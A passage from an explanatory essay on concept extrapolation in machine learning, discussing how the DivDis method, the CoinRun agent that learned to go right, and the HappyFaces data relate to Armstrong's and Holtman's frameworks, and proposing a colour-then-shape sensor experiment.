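The experiments also do not test naturalness as Armstrong defined it, because none of them measures the length of a rule in terms of a list of features. Instead, the network's own tendencies determine which rule it learns, and they can favour the wrong one, as they did when the CoinRun agent learned to go right. In DivDis, the penalty on shared information counteracts those tendencies by forcing the heads to learn different rules, whether or not a person would find the second rule natural.

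The experiments also don't introduce new features. The HappyFaces pictures show both the expression and the word from the start, and the CoinRun agent can see the coin throughout training. The classifiers and agents encounter new inputs, in Holtman's terms, but their sensors never reveal a property missing from the old data. To test that part of the framework, researchers could train a program on colour alone, add a shape sensor, and check whether it remeasures the original objects before scoring a red egg.
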